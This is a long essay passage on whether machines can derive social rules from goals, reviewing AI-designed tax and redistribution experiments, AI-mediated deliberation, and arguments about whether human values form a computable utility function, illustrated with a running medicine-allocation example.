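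Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot with a person hired to carry boxes across a room. A vase appears in their path, and neither the robot's reward nor the person's contract mentions vases. The robot knocks it over because it earns points only for moving boxes. The person walks round it because she expects to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Her contract works because courts and customs fill its gaps. A fixed list of norms would not solve the robot's problem, because the right answer changes with the situation. If the boxes contain urgent supplies for injured people, nobody minds a broken vase, unless the vase is sacred to those people and they believe that breaking it would hinder their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines to learn to predict what a community would condemn and to treat that as a penalty.

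This dependence on other people affects what a rule should contain. A drafter who can rely on nurses and courts may write only "in queue order". But if software will release the doses automatically, the drafter has to mention broken fridges, or at least give somebody the power to override the queue. A machine that derives the rule therefore needs information about who will apply it and how they are likely to fill its gaps.

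Gaps are as unavoidable as the penumbra, so that part of the limit holds in principle and applies to people too. Whether a machine can predict how others will fill them is a practical question. The robot in the example had only its reward to go on, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about broken vases and spoiled medicines. But predicting people's judgement correctly does not show that the judgement is right, as with the officials who made light of long journeys.

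### When there is no settled answer to predict

Predicting a community's judgement works only if the community has one. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish normative uncertainty, where a standard exists and the system has yet to learn it, from normative indeterminacy, where people have not agreed on a standard. They connect the distinction to three philosophical accounts of vagueness, which traditionally concern how many grains of sand make a heap. Applied to "early-stage", the accounts look like this:

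| Account of vagueness | Where "early-stage" ends | Feedback that its supporters favour |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | At a sharp boundary, though perhaps nobody knows where | Learning people's preferences from their behaviour |
| Ontic incomparabilism | At no single point, even for someone who knew every fact about the disease | Letting people reject the system |
| Semantic indeterminism | Wherever a community draws the line, and doctors and patients may draw it differently | Checking that results are fair across groups |

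Dobbe and colleagues find each kind of feedback inadequate on its own. Observing behaviour may be difficult or invade people's privacy. Rejecting a system doesn't produce a better one. Fairness checks don't settle which definition of fairness to use. They would combine all three and add dissent, which they define as deliberate feedback unlike anything the system has received before.

For example, the regulator's complaint form might have boxes for delays, side effects and wrong scores. A watchmaker with the disease writes that the mobility test measures how far he can walk, but he is losing the use of his hands. His complaint fits none of the boxes, and software that sorts complaints by past categories might file it under "wrong scores". If the regulator takes him seriously, it has to decide how much a weak hand should count compared with a weak leg. Dobbe and colleagues, following the philosopher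 Ruth Chang, call such a decision a hard choice. The options are similarly important, but neither is better and they are not exactly equal, so more measurement will not settle the choice.

The case for continued feedback does not depend on which account of vagueness is right, because even someone who believes in a hidden boundary needs evidence of where it lies. Nor does a human have to draft the revised rule, since a machine could read the watchmaker's letter and propose a new test. But feedback alone does not determine whose objection should prevail. Dobbe and colleagues treat deliberation as the goal of AI safety as well as a means to it. Their view is close to the democratic objection that citizens should have a share in making even perfect rules. Where people have not settled on a standard, no data contain the answer. This is a limit in principle, and it applies equally to human regulators.

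### Learning from the record

Institutions record much of what they learn. The researcher John Nay has proposed that AI systems learn a society's values from its law. Statutes, regulations and judgments contain many examples of how people turned vague aims into decisions, including how courts filled gaps and interpreted words like "reasonable". In a democracy, laws also have a better claim to represent the public than any ethical theory a developer might choose. A machine deriving the medicine rule could study decades of disputes over scarce treatments and the amendments that followed when doctors found loopholes.

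Law is an incomplete record of values. It is legal to make a child cry, for example, and some laws are unjust. Nay's proposal also supports machine lawmaking less than it may seem to. Nay wants only people to make the law, so that it keeps expressing human values that machines can learn. If machines wrote most new rules, later systems would increasingly learn from rules written by earlier ones.

The supply of human knowledge could also shrink. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a society in which people who work on their own problems also add to everyone's general knowledge. Accurate AI advice gives them less reason to do that work. If they readily cut back and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though the personal advice remains good. This result is theoretical. Under the medicine rule, doctors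 who have to work out for themselves which patients tolerate the drug may publish what they find, while doctors who follow a model's recommendation have less to report. In the paper's model, better sharing of what people learn makes a collapse less likely, so the regulator could pay some clinics to keep investigating and publish their results.

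## Experiments in which machines designed rules

Since 2020, researchers have let machines derive rules for small economies and discussion groups, and have compared the results with rules that people devised. Each experiment needed a goal for the machine, people or simulated people whose reactions it could learn from, and a test of whether the new rule was better. Even if the machine did the rest of the work, its designers may still have had the hardest part, which was choosing the goal and the test.

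### Taxes in a simulated economy

The earliest of these systems, the AI Economist (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), learned to set income tax rates in a simulated economy. Four workers gather wood and stone on a grid of 25 by 25 squares, trade them, and build houses for coins. The most skilled worker earns up to three times as much per house as the least skilled. Workers gain utility from coins and lose it through labour. At the start of each of ten tax years, a planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the simulation divides the revenue equally among the workers.

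The workers and the planner both learn by trial and error. The workers look for behaviour that raises their own utility after tax, and the planner looks for tax rates that raise a social welfare score. Each side keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve, so training can easily go wrong. For instance, if taxes are very high early on, the workers may learn that work never pays. The researchers therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then introduced taxes under a cap that rose gradually.

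The researchers compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax. In a simple economy that satisfied the formula's assumptions, the planner found almost the same rates. In the more complex world with four workers, it beat the formula by 8 per cent on a measure of total utility that gives poorer workers more weight, and by 12 per cent on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent respectively.

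The formula did worse because it treats workers as independent of one another. When the tax on high incomes rose, the best builder bought less wood and stone, so the poorest workers lost income even though they never paid that rate. Past records also gave a misleading estimate of how strongly incomes respond to tax. The estimated elasticity was about 0.87, but the formula worked best when the researchers assumed about 3. The planner avoided this form of the Lucas critique because it could observe how workers responded to each new schedule. Its schedule still did better when some workers learned to dodge tax by alternating between high-income and low-income years.

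This is good evidence that a machine can take people's responses into account when it derives a rule, if it can observe them. But the simulated workers could only do what the program allowed, whereas a real builder might emigrate or lobby for a lower rate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) raises the same concern about responses outside the model.

In an earlier version of the project, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) paid US participants to play a five-minute version of the simulation in groups of four, without trading, under the machine's schedule and three alternatives. In 51 usable games, the schedule did about as well as Saez's formula on equality multiplied by productivity. In another 60, it beat all three alternatives on a welfare measure that favours the poorest. It achieved these results even though participants blocked one another's access to resources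 and trapped rivals in corners, which the simulated workers had not done.

### One economy, three preferred rules

In all these tests the researchers supplied the planner's goal and then judged its schedule by a similar formula. This matters because gains in equality came with losses in output. In the 2020 simulations, the machine's schedule raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered output by 11 per cent compared with no tax. Pooling all income and dividing it equally produced perfect equality but very little output.

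Suppose that without taxes, output is 1,000 coins and equality is 0.40, on a scale where 1 is perfect equality, and that full redistribution reduces output to 350 coins. I made up these three figures for illustration. The measured changes were a 47 per cent rise in equality and an 11 per cent fall in output, so the machine's schedule would produce an equality of 0.588 and an output of 890 coins.

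| Rule | Equality | Output | Score: output only | Score: equality × output | Score: equality² × output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0.400 | 1,000 | **1,000** | 400 | 160 |
| Machine's schedule | 0.588 | 890 | 890 | **523** | 308 |
| Full redistribution | 1.000 | 350 | 350 | 350 | **350** |

Each score favours a different rule. The simulation can estimate equality and output, but nothing in it determines which score to use. Even multiplying the two involves a judgement, because a 10 per cent gain in equality then makes up for a loss of about 9 per cent in output. If equality is squared first, the same gain makes up for a loss of about 17 per cent.

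The table can only help choose among three existing rules, whereas a planner trained on a new score may find a new rule. In the 2021 simulations with ten workers, the planner learned clearly different tax schedules for its two goals, with lower rates overall when the goal was equality multiplied by productivity. With four workers the schedules were similar, so changing the goal does not always change the schedule much. The choice of goal could also change the ranking of the human-made rules. Saez's formula always beat a version of the US federal tax on weighted utility, but the US tax often did better on equality multiplied by productivity.

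### A language model sets the taxes

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the specially trained planner with an ordinary language model. The planner read a record of past tax rates and the welfare scores they produced, then proposed changes of up to 20 percentage points to the rate in each bracket. The researchers again chose the score, which weighted each worker's utility by the inverse of their income, so a gain for someone earning $20,000 counted five times as much as an equal gain for someone earning $100,000.

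The same kind of language model also simulated the 100 workers. Each had a short biography, with incomes and occupations based on US census data. One was a 32-year-old entrepreneur who saw higher taxes as a punishment for success. In the main version, the model classified each worker as satisfied or dissatisfied with the taxes, and dissatisfied workers lost utility.

The planner's schedule raised the welfare score by 93 per cent over the actual US rates of 2024. A search that varied the rates step by step raised it by 114 per cent, and Saez's formula also scored higher than the planner in a simpler economy with three brackets. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports an improvement over Saez's solutions. The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is much smaller than today's leading models, so its shortfall is weak evidence about what those models could do.

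A more lasting problem is that the feedback comes from simulated entrepreneurs. If the model wrongly predicts how entrepreneurs react to taxes, the planner's reasoning and the simulated reactions may contain the same error, with no real entrepreneurs to correct it. The gain of 93 per cent therefore shows that the planner can improve a score in a simulation generated by the model. A larger model might imitate people better, but the researchers would need real people to check.

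Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off. Among 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose or fell with the quality of the winner's policy. Voting gave the simulated workers some influence over the aims, but the results depended on who could form a majority.

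### A redistribution rule that players voted for

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind had already trained a system to find the redistribution rule that would win the most votes from real people in an investment game (*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, 2022).

Four players receive coins in each round and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule divides it among them. Suppose one rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while three poor players have 2 coins each and contribute them all. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three familiar principles divide it in very different ways:

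| Rule | Shares depend on | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nothing; all are equal | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

None of these rules is ideal. Under equal shares, players can benefit from the fund without contributing, and contributions fall over time. The libertarian rule encourages contributions but preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player has little reason to give more, which keeps the fund small.

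The researchers recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate how they contributed and voted. The design system then tested rules on these imitations and learned which won more votes. New people played under the resulting rule, and the researchers used data from those games to improve the imitations, then repeated the process.

In the main test, groups drawn from 2,508 new participants played ten rounds under the machine's rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to use in a final, paid round. The machine's rule won 66.2 per cent of votes against strict egalitarianism, 60.8 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian one. In the most unequal games, it had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule. The machine's rule was broadly similar to the liberal egalitarian one, but paid almost nothing to players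 who contributed less than about half of their coins.

A further experiment tested whether the system needed to learn from people. The researchers trained a second version on simulated players who only maximised their earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, this version paid mostly the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. When real people played, the rich ones contributed less, which left everyone worse off, including the poor. Of 736 participants, 57.2 per cent preferred the rule that the system had learned from simulated players that imitated people. The result supports the argument that a rule-maker needs to know how people respond, and it shows that a machine can acquire that knowledge from records and trials.

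The machine also did well against human designers. Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players for about an hour as referees who would divide the fund, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Among 244 new players, 63.3 per cent preferred the machine's rule. The referees had the same goal as the machine, which makes the comparison fairer than most, but they were not experienced legislators.

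The experiment is strong evidence that a machine can derive a rule from a goal without merely copying rules people already had. It barely tests the grounding argument, because the rule governed coins and the software counted every coin exactly. Nobody had to decide whether something was a contribution, whereas a clinic has to decide whether a patient is at an early stage. The machine also needed no authority of its own, because the researchers programmed the game to apply its rule and the participants had agreed to play.

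The players had more influence over the aims than anyone in the tax experiments did, but the researchers still chose majority voting and gave each player one vote. Koster and colleagues warn that aiming for majority support can favour a majority at a minority's expense, and suggest changing the goal to protect minorities. Someone would still have to decide how much protection to add. They also deny that their results support "AI government", and want elected representatives to remain in charge of implementing policies.

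### A change of goal

Much of the same team published a follow-up, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025). They trained a system to maximise the total amount players took home, instead of the number of votes its rule received.

The game resembles the management of a fishery. A common pool starts with 200 units, and in each round a rule allocates some of them to four players. Whatever a player returns to the pool grows by 40 per cent, up to the pool's limit, and the player keeps the rest. If the players return too little, the pool runs out and the game ends.

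In the first experiment, 160 groups of four played for up to 40 rounds, and 40 of those groups played under the machine's rule. Equal allocation usually led to collapse, because players could keep their share and still receive as much as everyone else in the next round. When allocation was proportional to what each player had returned, 60 per cent of games lasted to the end. None of those games ended with all four players still active, because a player who received little could return little, and then received even less.

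The machine's rule produced about 150 per cent more total surplus than the proportional rule, the best alternative. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality where 0 is perfect equality, was just over 0.2 under the machine's rule and just under 0.4 under the proportional rule. The machine's rule varied in generosity with the size of the pool. It often excluded players who returned too little, but soon let them back in.

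Equality improved although the researchers had not asked for it, because keeping all the players active in this game was good for both equality and total surplus. With the medicine, the regulator could not assume that one policy would serve both goals, since the patients who would gain the most years of healthy life may not be the worst off.

The researchers also studied the trained system and used their findings to write a simpler rule that people could understand. This rule sustained the pool as well as the machine's own rule, and players liked it more. A regulator could likewise let a machine search for a good policy, then ask people to express its main idea in a rule that patients can read and challenge. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), the team's broader review, covers similar work on auctions and taxes.

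### Statements that a group can accept

Tax rates and payouts are numbers, but most governance rules are text. The Habermas Machine, a DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafts text that people with different views can accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports testing it with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom.

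Small groups, typically of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote a short opinion in private. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used a voting rule to combine the predicted rankings and showed the group the most promising statements. The members ranked these themselves and criticised the winner, and the system wrote a revised version.

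To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 439 participants in 75 groups and made one member of each group a mediator. The mediators received some training and a bonus for statements that the group preferred, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

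Discussion through the machine also changed people's minds. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions showed no such increase. The researchers found a similar effect in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population. These results support the claim that a poll taken before a discussion can miss the preferences people have afterwards. They also show that a machine can mediate the discussion and use what emerges from it.

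Minorities made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the drafting did not underweight them. A good compromise can still rest on false beliefs, because the system does not check facts. If everyone in a group wrongly thought a medicine was harmless to the liver, the machine might produce a popular statement that included the error.

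A group statement is also much easier to accept than a rule, because it need not settle on a single policy and nobody has to obey it. Five patients might all endorse a paragraph about fairness to both early-stage and late-stage patients while disagreeing about who should get the next dose. To test whether machines can derive rules, the researchers would have had to ask for something like a cut-off score, and then check whether people still supported it once they knew whom it excluded.

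### Who chooses how to combine opinions

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) begins with a rule much like the one for the medicine, the US rule for allocating donor kidneys. In the early 2000s, many people thought the system was unfair to some groups, including older patients. Public consultation produced a new formula with ten variables, which doctors and patients widely praised, but the process took 20 years. A machine that drafts a compromise in seconds could make such consultations much faster.

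The designers would still have to decide how to combine people's opinions. In an earlier version of the system, researchers tried a utilitarian method, which gives everyone's preferences equal weight, and a Rawlsian one, which counts only those of the most dissatisfied person. Suppose four patients rate a draft at 9 out of 10 and a fifth rates it at 1, while all five rate another draft at 6. The utilitarian method picks the first draft, with an average of 7.4, and the Rawlsian method picks the second. Tessler and colleagues regard the choice of method as a transparent way to build different ideas of fairness into the system. The choice is transparent, but Arrow's theorem rules out any method of combining rankings that meets every reasonable demand.

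Some critics object to agreement as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by Volpe that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy. The objection has some force for the medicine rule, because late-stage patients may prefer to be told clearly that they lost rather than be given a compromise that hides it.

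People's time is a more practical constraint. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and return as a discussion develops, however fast the mediator works. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. This would save time, but the criticisms of each draft would then be based on a model's estimate of what people think. A representative could have made the late-stage patient's offer at the regulator's hearing, but she would still have had to confirm that she meant it.

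### Constitutions for AI agents

Some recent experiments produce texts that look more like law, though for societies of AI agents instead of people. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) treats a constitution as a set of rules in ordinary language, each with a name, guidance and a priority. If several rules apply, the agents follow the one with the highest priority. An automated search looks for constitutions under which the agents make collective progress and avoid destructive behaviour.

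*Internal vs. External* (2026) compares such a search with agents that amend their own constitution. The agents see the current rules and figures on how their society is doing, and can propose adding, changing or repealing rules, but must give reasons. This covers more of a legislature's work than the tax experiments do, since the agents have to diagnose a problem, draft a remedy and defend it.

The researchers already tell the agents what to look for, asking in the prompt whether agents are being eliminated and how the rules could better balance "survival and productivity". An agent that thought its society should value something else, such as leisure, would have to argue against its own instructions. The rules also have force only because the researchers' software presents them to the agents as the constitution. The experiments can test whether machines write rules that other machines can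 use, but a regulator could not use a good result to predict how patients or doctors would respond to similar rules.

### Why a training score cannot settle the question of values

The systems that learned tax rates and payouts all started from a score the researchers had chosen, such as weighted utility, votes or total surplus. These experiments cannot show whether human values as a whole form a computable function, because they replace those values with a function that is computable.

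Votes come closest to letting people supply their own values, but even predicting votes perfectly may not reveal a stable ranking of outcomes. A player who has just lost money under one rule may vote for the other out of annoyance, then vote differently the next day. Democratic AI needed to predict only the vote cast right after the loss.

Researchers could ask a language model to choose the goal as well. They would then need a way to judge its choice, and any score they used would be another goal that they had chosen. They could ask the people affected instead, but would still have to decide whom to ask and how to combine the answers. Human legislators face the same difficulty when someone asks whether they pursued the right aims.

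A machine could still help people choose. The regulator could have it derive one rule that maximises years of healthy life, another that favours the worst off, and a third that uses a lottery. The regulator could then publish how each rule would probably affect the 6,000 patients. Some people who supported an aim in the abstract might change their minds when they saw who would go without the medicine.

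## Whether human values form a computable function

A machine that served people's values directly, without a score chosen by its designers, would need v, the function that scores how good outcomes are. Economists call it a utility function. People who say that human values are not computable deny that a machine could have v, but they may mean any of four things:

- No such function exists, because people's values do not put outcomes on a single scale.
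- The function exists, but no algorithm computes it.
- An algorithm could compute it, but nobody can work out which function it is by watching what people do.
- The function is computable but extremely complicated.

The claim about complexity is probably true, but it describes a practical limit. A function with a billion exceptions is still computable. So is every function on a finite number of outcomes, since a program could contain a table of all the scores. A value function can be uncomputable only if there are infinitely many possible outcomes, for instance because the future never ends.

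### Options that no single number can rank

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, numbers can represent someone's preferences only if the preferences are complete and transitive, as the ordering of numbers is. Preferences are complete if the person can rank any two options, even if only as equals. They are transitive if a person who ranks a above b and b above c also ranks a above c.

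Real preferences are often incomplete. One of the encyclopedia's examples is a person who cannot say which would be worse, the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. More thought might reveal a ranking the person had all along. It might also lead to either ranking, depending on how the thinking went, or to none at all. A machine could discover the person's ranking only if one already existed.

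Ruth Chang describes the options in a hard choice as "on a par" when neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Suppose rule A for the medicine gains 6,000 years of healthy life and treats 300 of the worst-off patients, while rule B gains 5,000 years and treats 900. The regulator's board thinks neither rule is better. If the two were exactly equal, any improvement to A would make it the better rule. But when the staff produce a version, A+, that gains 6,050 years and treats 310 of the worst-off, the board still does not think it is better than B.

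No function v can reproduce these judgements. If v(A) and v(B) differ, v ranks one rule above the other. If they are equal, v(A+) is higher than both, so v ranks A+ above B. Someone who believes that vague words have hidden sharp boundaries could reply that one rule is better and the board does not know which, but the board would still have no way to find out.

Parity rules out a single score, but a computer can still narrow the choice if it keeps two scores for each rule and ranks one rule above another only when it scores higher on both. It would discard A, because A+ gains more years and treats more of the worst-off patients, and return A+ and B. Somebody would still have to choose between them, and a legislature in the same position would have to vote without a ranking.

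Transitivity can fail too. The encyclopedia describes 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later cup with one grain more than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may value each cup exactly as much as the next and still prefer the first to the last. Waiting times for the medicine may work the same way, since one more day makes no noticeable difference to a patient but a year does. A program can represent such preferences by scoring each option and counting one as better than another only if its score is higher by more than a fixed threshold.

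A stamp collector with circular preferences might prefer stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and pay ten cents for each swap she likes. If she starts with A, after three swaps she has A again and is 30 cents poorer. No utility function fits her preferences, but a three-line table describes them completely, so preferences can be easy to compute even when no value function exists.

### When one value always comes first

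Suppose the regulator puts safety before everything else. It compares two rules by safety and considers their benefits only if they are exactly equally safe. Such preferences are called lexicographic because dictionaries sort words in the same way, by the first letter, using the second only to break ties. These preferences are complete and transitive. In *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, Varma (1989) criticises a finance textbook for stating that these two properties guarantee a utility function.

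A single score could enforce the ban on treating patients with damaged livers because a decision either respected the ban or did not. The score fails when an outcome is a pair (s, b), where safety s and benefit b can each be any real number.

Suppose some function v represented the regulator's order. At every safety level s, the outcome (s, 1) is better than (s, 0), so v(s, 1) is greater than v(s, 0). There is a fraction between any two different real numbers, so we can choose one between these two values and call it q(s).

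If t is a higher safety level than s, then (t, 0) is better than (s, 1) because safety comes first, so the gap for t lies entirely above the gap for s. This makes q(t) larger than q(s), so every safety level has its own fraction. But the mathematician Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers, unlike the fractions, cannot all fit into a single endless list. There are too few fractions for every safety level to have its own, so v cannot exist.

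In general, a utility function exists exactly when some list of options is dense in the order (Varma, *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*, 1989). This means that whenever one option is better than another, the list contains an option that ranks between them or ties with one of them. Any such option for (s, 1) and (s, 0) must have safety s, so the list would need a different entry for every real number s.

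A machine can still apply the rule to options that somebody can write down. If two options have safety levels of 0.98 and 0.97, a program picks the safer one, and if both are at 0.98, it compares their benefits.

Pairs of fractions even have a computable utility function. We can list all the pairs in a fixed order and give the first a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. The utility of x, v(x), is the total weight of all the pairs that are worse than x. If x is better than y, v(x) includes everything in v(y) plus the weight of y, so v(x) is larger. A program can calculate v(x) to within a millionth by checking the first 20 pairs on the list.

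The options do need finite descriptions. Suppose the program instead receives each safety level as an endless decimal, one digit at a time. If both levels begin 0.980000, it cannot determine whether they are equal or will differ at some later digit, so it cannot determine whether to compare the benefits. Richter and Wong (1996) prove in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand* that every computable preference over quantities a program can only approximate in this way is continuous, meaning that small enough changes never reverse it, and has a computable utility function. A tiny change in safety can reverse a lexicographic preference, so no program can apply one to such quantities. The regulator could avoid the problem by rounding, which would treat two rules as equally safe if their measured risks differed only in the tenth decimal place.

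Under a strictly lexicographic rule, the regulator would have to reject a medicine that cured every patient if it raised the risk of liver damage by one in a billion. Few people would accept the rule once they saw this. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (Herzberg, 2009) shows that some preferences of this kind have a utility function if its values can come from a richer system than the real numbers, in which one quantity may be infinitely larger than another.

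### A button that nobody may ever press

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) gives an example of a value function that exists but that no algorithm can compute. In it, someone can press a button on any day. Pressing it is worth 10 points, however late it happens, and never pressing it is worth −10. The argument also works with the simpler values 1 and 0.

Each possible future corresponds to an endless string of digits, one for each day, with a 1 on the day of the press and 0 on all other days. If the press comes on the fourth day, the string begins 0001. The utility function returns 1 if the string contains a 1 and 0 otherwise. A program computes this function if, for any margin of error, it reads finitely many digits, stops and prints an answer within that margin.

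Suppose there is such a program. Given the string that contains only zeros and a margin of 1/4, it reads some finite number of digits, say the first 1,000, and prints a number no higher than 1/4. Given a string with 1,000 zeros followed by a 1, and the same margin, it reads the same digits and prints the same number, but the correct answer is now 1. However many digits the program reads, a 1 after them would make its answer wrong, so no program computes the function.

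A person watching the button has the same difficulty, because seeing a press would answer the question, but even a thousand days without one would not rule out a later press. If a computer controls the button, reading its code does not help in general, because predicting whether a program will ever press it is a version of the halting problem.

The example depends on valuing a very late press as much as an early one. Suppose instead that a press is worth 1/2 on the first day, 1/4 on the second, and half the previous day's value on each later day. After 20 days without a press, the final value must be between 0 and a millionth, so a program can stop reading. A deadline also makes the function computable, because whether someone presses the button within 100 years depends on fewer than 37,000 digits.

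Some human values seem to have no time limit. People writing a constitution may want the state never to torture anyone again, and may care about the thirtieth century as much as the next decade. They can state this value in one sentence, although nobody could check an endless future against it. A finite mind can therefore hold a value whose utility function is uncomputable, and neither the people writing the constitution nor a machine drafting for them could compute that function.

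### Scoring events instead of whole futures

Demski thinks the mistake is to require a score for every complete future, and he does not conclude that values are beyond machines. He proposes that an agent instead score events such as "somebody presses the button this week". The idea comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker.

For the scores to be consistent, an event that can happen in two mutually exclusive ways must score the average of those two ways' scores, weighted by how likely each is. For example, suppose a delivery of the medicine has an 80 per cent chance of arriving on time, which scores 10, and otherwise arrives late, which scores 5. The delivery then scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9.

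To apply this to the button, suppose an agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to never pressing it, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to pressing it on the second and so on. The score of its situation is the probability that it ever presses, which starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/3 after one day without a press, 1/5 after two, 1/9 after three and 1/(1 + 2<sup>n</sup>) after n. The agent can calculate each score exactly, although no program computes the utility of a whole future. It can also see that pressing now scores 1, so it would press at once.

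The proposal also lets an agent assign utility to events described in its own concepts. If utility were a function of the physical state of the universe, it would have to identify patients and fairness from a description of particles. Under the proposal, a regulator can assign utility to an event like "rural patients get their liver tests" without describing the particles involved.

Demski's solution works less well when waiting has some benefit. The version he favours uses logical induction, a method of giving probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. He concedes that an agent using this method could put off pressing the button forever while always believing that it would eventually press it. People watching might object strongly, and Demski has not worked out how to give the agent the feedback that would correct this.

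### The random program

In a review of Demski's post, the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy agrees that people value things like human welfare rather than arrangements of particles. But she doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and thinks researchers should first understand the computable ones properly. She also argues that scoring events works in Demski's example only because the probabilities are convenient.

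In her counterexample, someone flips a fair coin repeatedly to write a random program, runs it, and presses the button on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. The chance of a press within any finite period is easy to compute in principle. A program can read at most n coin flips in its first n steps, so a computer can try every sequence of n flips and count how many lead to a press. But the chance that the person ever presses the button is the chance that a random program stops, called Chaitin's constant, which no algorithm can compute to arbitrary accuracy.

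To see why, suppose somebody knew its first n binary digits. They could run all programs side by side and add up the probabilities of those that had stopped, until the total matched the known digits. Any program of n digits or fewer that was still running would never stop, because stopping would add at least 1/2<sup>n</sup> to the total and push it above the true value. They would then know which of these programs ever stop. An algorithm that produced the digits for every n would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

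In this case the score of the event "somebody ever presses" is no more computable than the utility of a whole future. Kosoy is right that Demski's method offers no general guarantee. But her example gives little reason to doubt that a machine could evaluate the medicine rule, since deciding who gets medicine doesn't involve running random programs forever. The rule covers 6,000 patients for one year. If the regulator records what happens to each of them with finite precision, there are finitely many possible records, so every function on them is computable.

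### From consistent choices to a computable function

Decision theorists often start from choices and ask what utility function would explain them. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered choices between gambles, such as a treatment with a 70 per cent chance of success. They assumed three axioms:

- The person can rank any two gambles, and the rankings are transitive.
- If Q is at least as good as P, it remains so when the person has the same chance of getting some third gamble instead of either one.
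- No gamble is infinitely better or worse than another, so if Q ranks between P and R, some mixture of P and R is no better than Q and some other mixture is no worse.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who satisfies their axioms chooses as if to maximise the average value of some utility function, but their theorem does not in general show how to compute that function. *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* (Lopez-Wild, 2024) shows that preferences satisfying the axioms have a computable utility function if they also meet a further condition. The preferences must be continuous, and for any simple gamble, one algorithm must be able to list everything the person strictly prefers to it, and another everything strictly worse. A simple gamble has finitely many outcomes, taken from a standard list, with fractions as probabilities.

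The proof builds the function from the preferences, much as a researcher might score treatment outcomes by questioning a patient. If no treatment scores 0 and full recovery scores 1, the researcher can score partial recovery by asking the patient to compare it with gambles between the two. If the patient prefers partial recovery to a 60 per cent chance of full recovery, but prefers an 80 per cent chance to partial recovery, the score lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Further comparisons narrow the range. If the score is exactly 0.7, the comparison with a 70 per cent chance never produces an answer, because the patient has no strict preference. But comparisons with 69 and 71 per cent do, so the algorithm can get as close to the score as it needs to.

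So anyone who maintains that a person's utility function is uncomputable has to identify a condition that the person's preferences break. Preferences that treat some options as on a par break the first axiom, and preferences that give safety strict priority break the third.

The button example satisfies all three axioms but violates continuity. The later the press comes, the longer that future matches one in which nobody ever presses. Yet a press on day one million is better than a coin flip between pressing and never pressing, and the coin flip is better than never pressing. Lopez-Wild's theorem is therefore consistent with Demski's argument.

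Lopez-Wild also proves a partial converse. A computable utility function produces preferences that meet all the conditions if the set of outcomes is "computably compact". Roughly, this means that an algorithm can take any infinite collection of regions that covers the outcomes and find finitely many that still cover them. The numbers from 0 to 1 have this property, but the whole number line does not. Whether the converse holds without computable compactness is an open question.

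Even if people's utility functions are computable, the equilibrium of their economy may not be. *Non-computability of competitive equilibrium* (Wong and Richter, 1999) describes an economy whose components are all computable but which has no computable equilibrium.

### Preferences and mistakes

Lopez-Wild's method takes a person's preferences as given, but an observer sees only what people do, and people make mistakes. If a patient on the medicine keeps missing his monthly liver test, there are at least two possible explanations, and they support opposite rules.

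| What the patient wants | How well he acts on it | Rule that would serve him |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid liver damage | Badly, because he forgets appointments | Keep the test and send reminders |
| To avoid hospitals, even at some risk | Well, because he stays away on purpose | Make the test optional |

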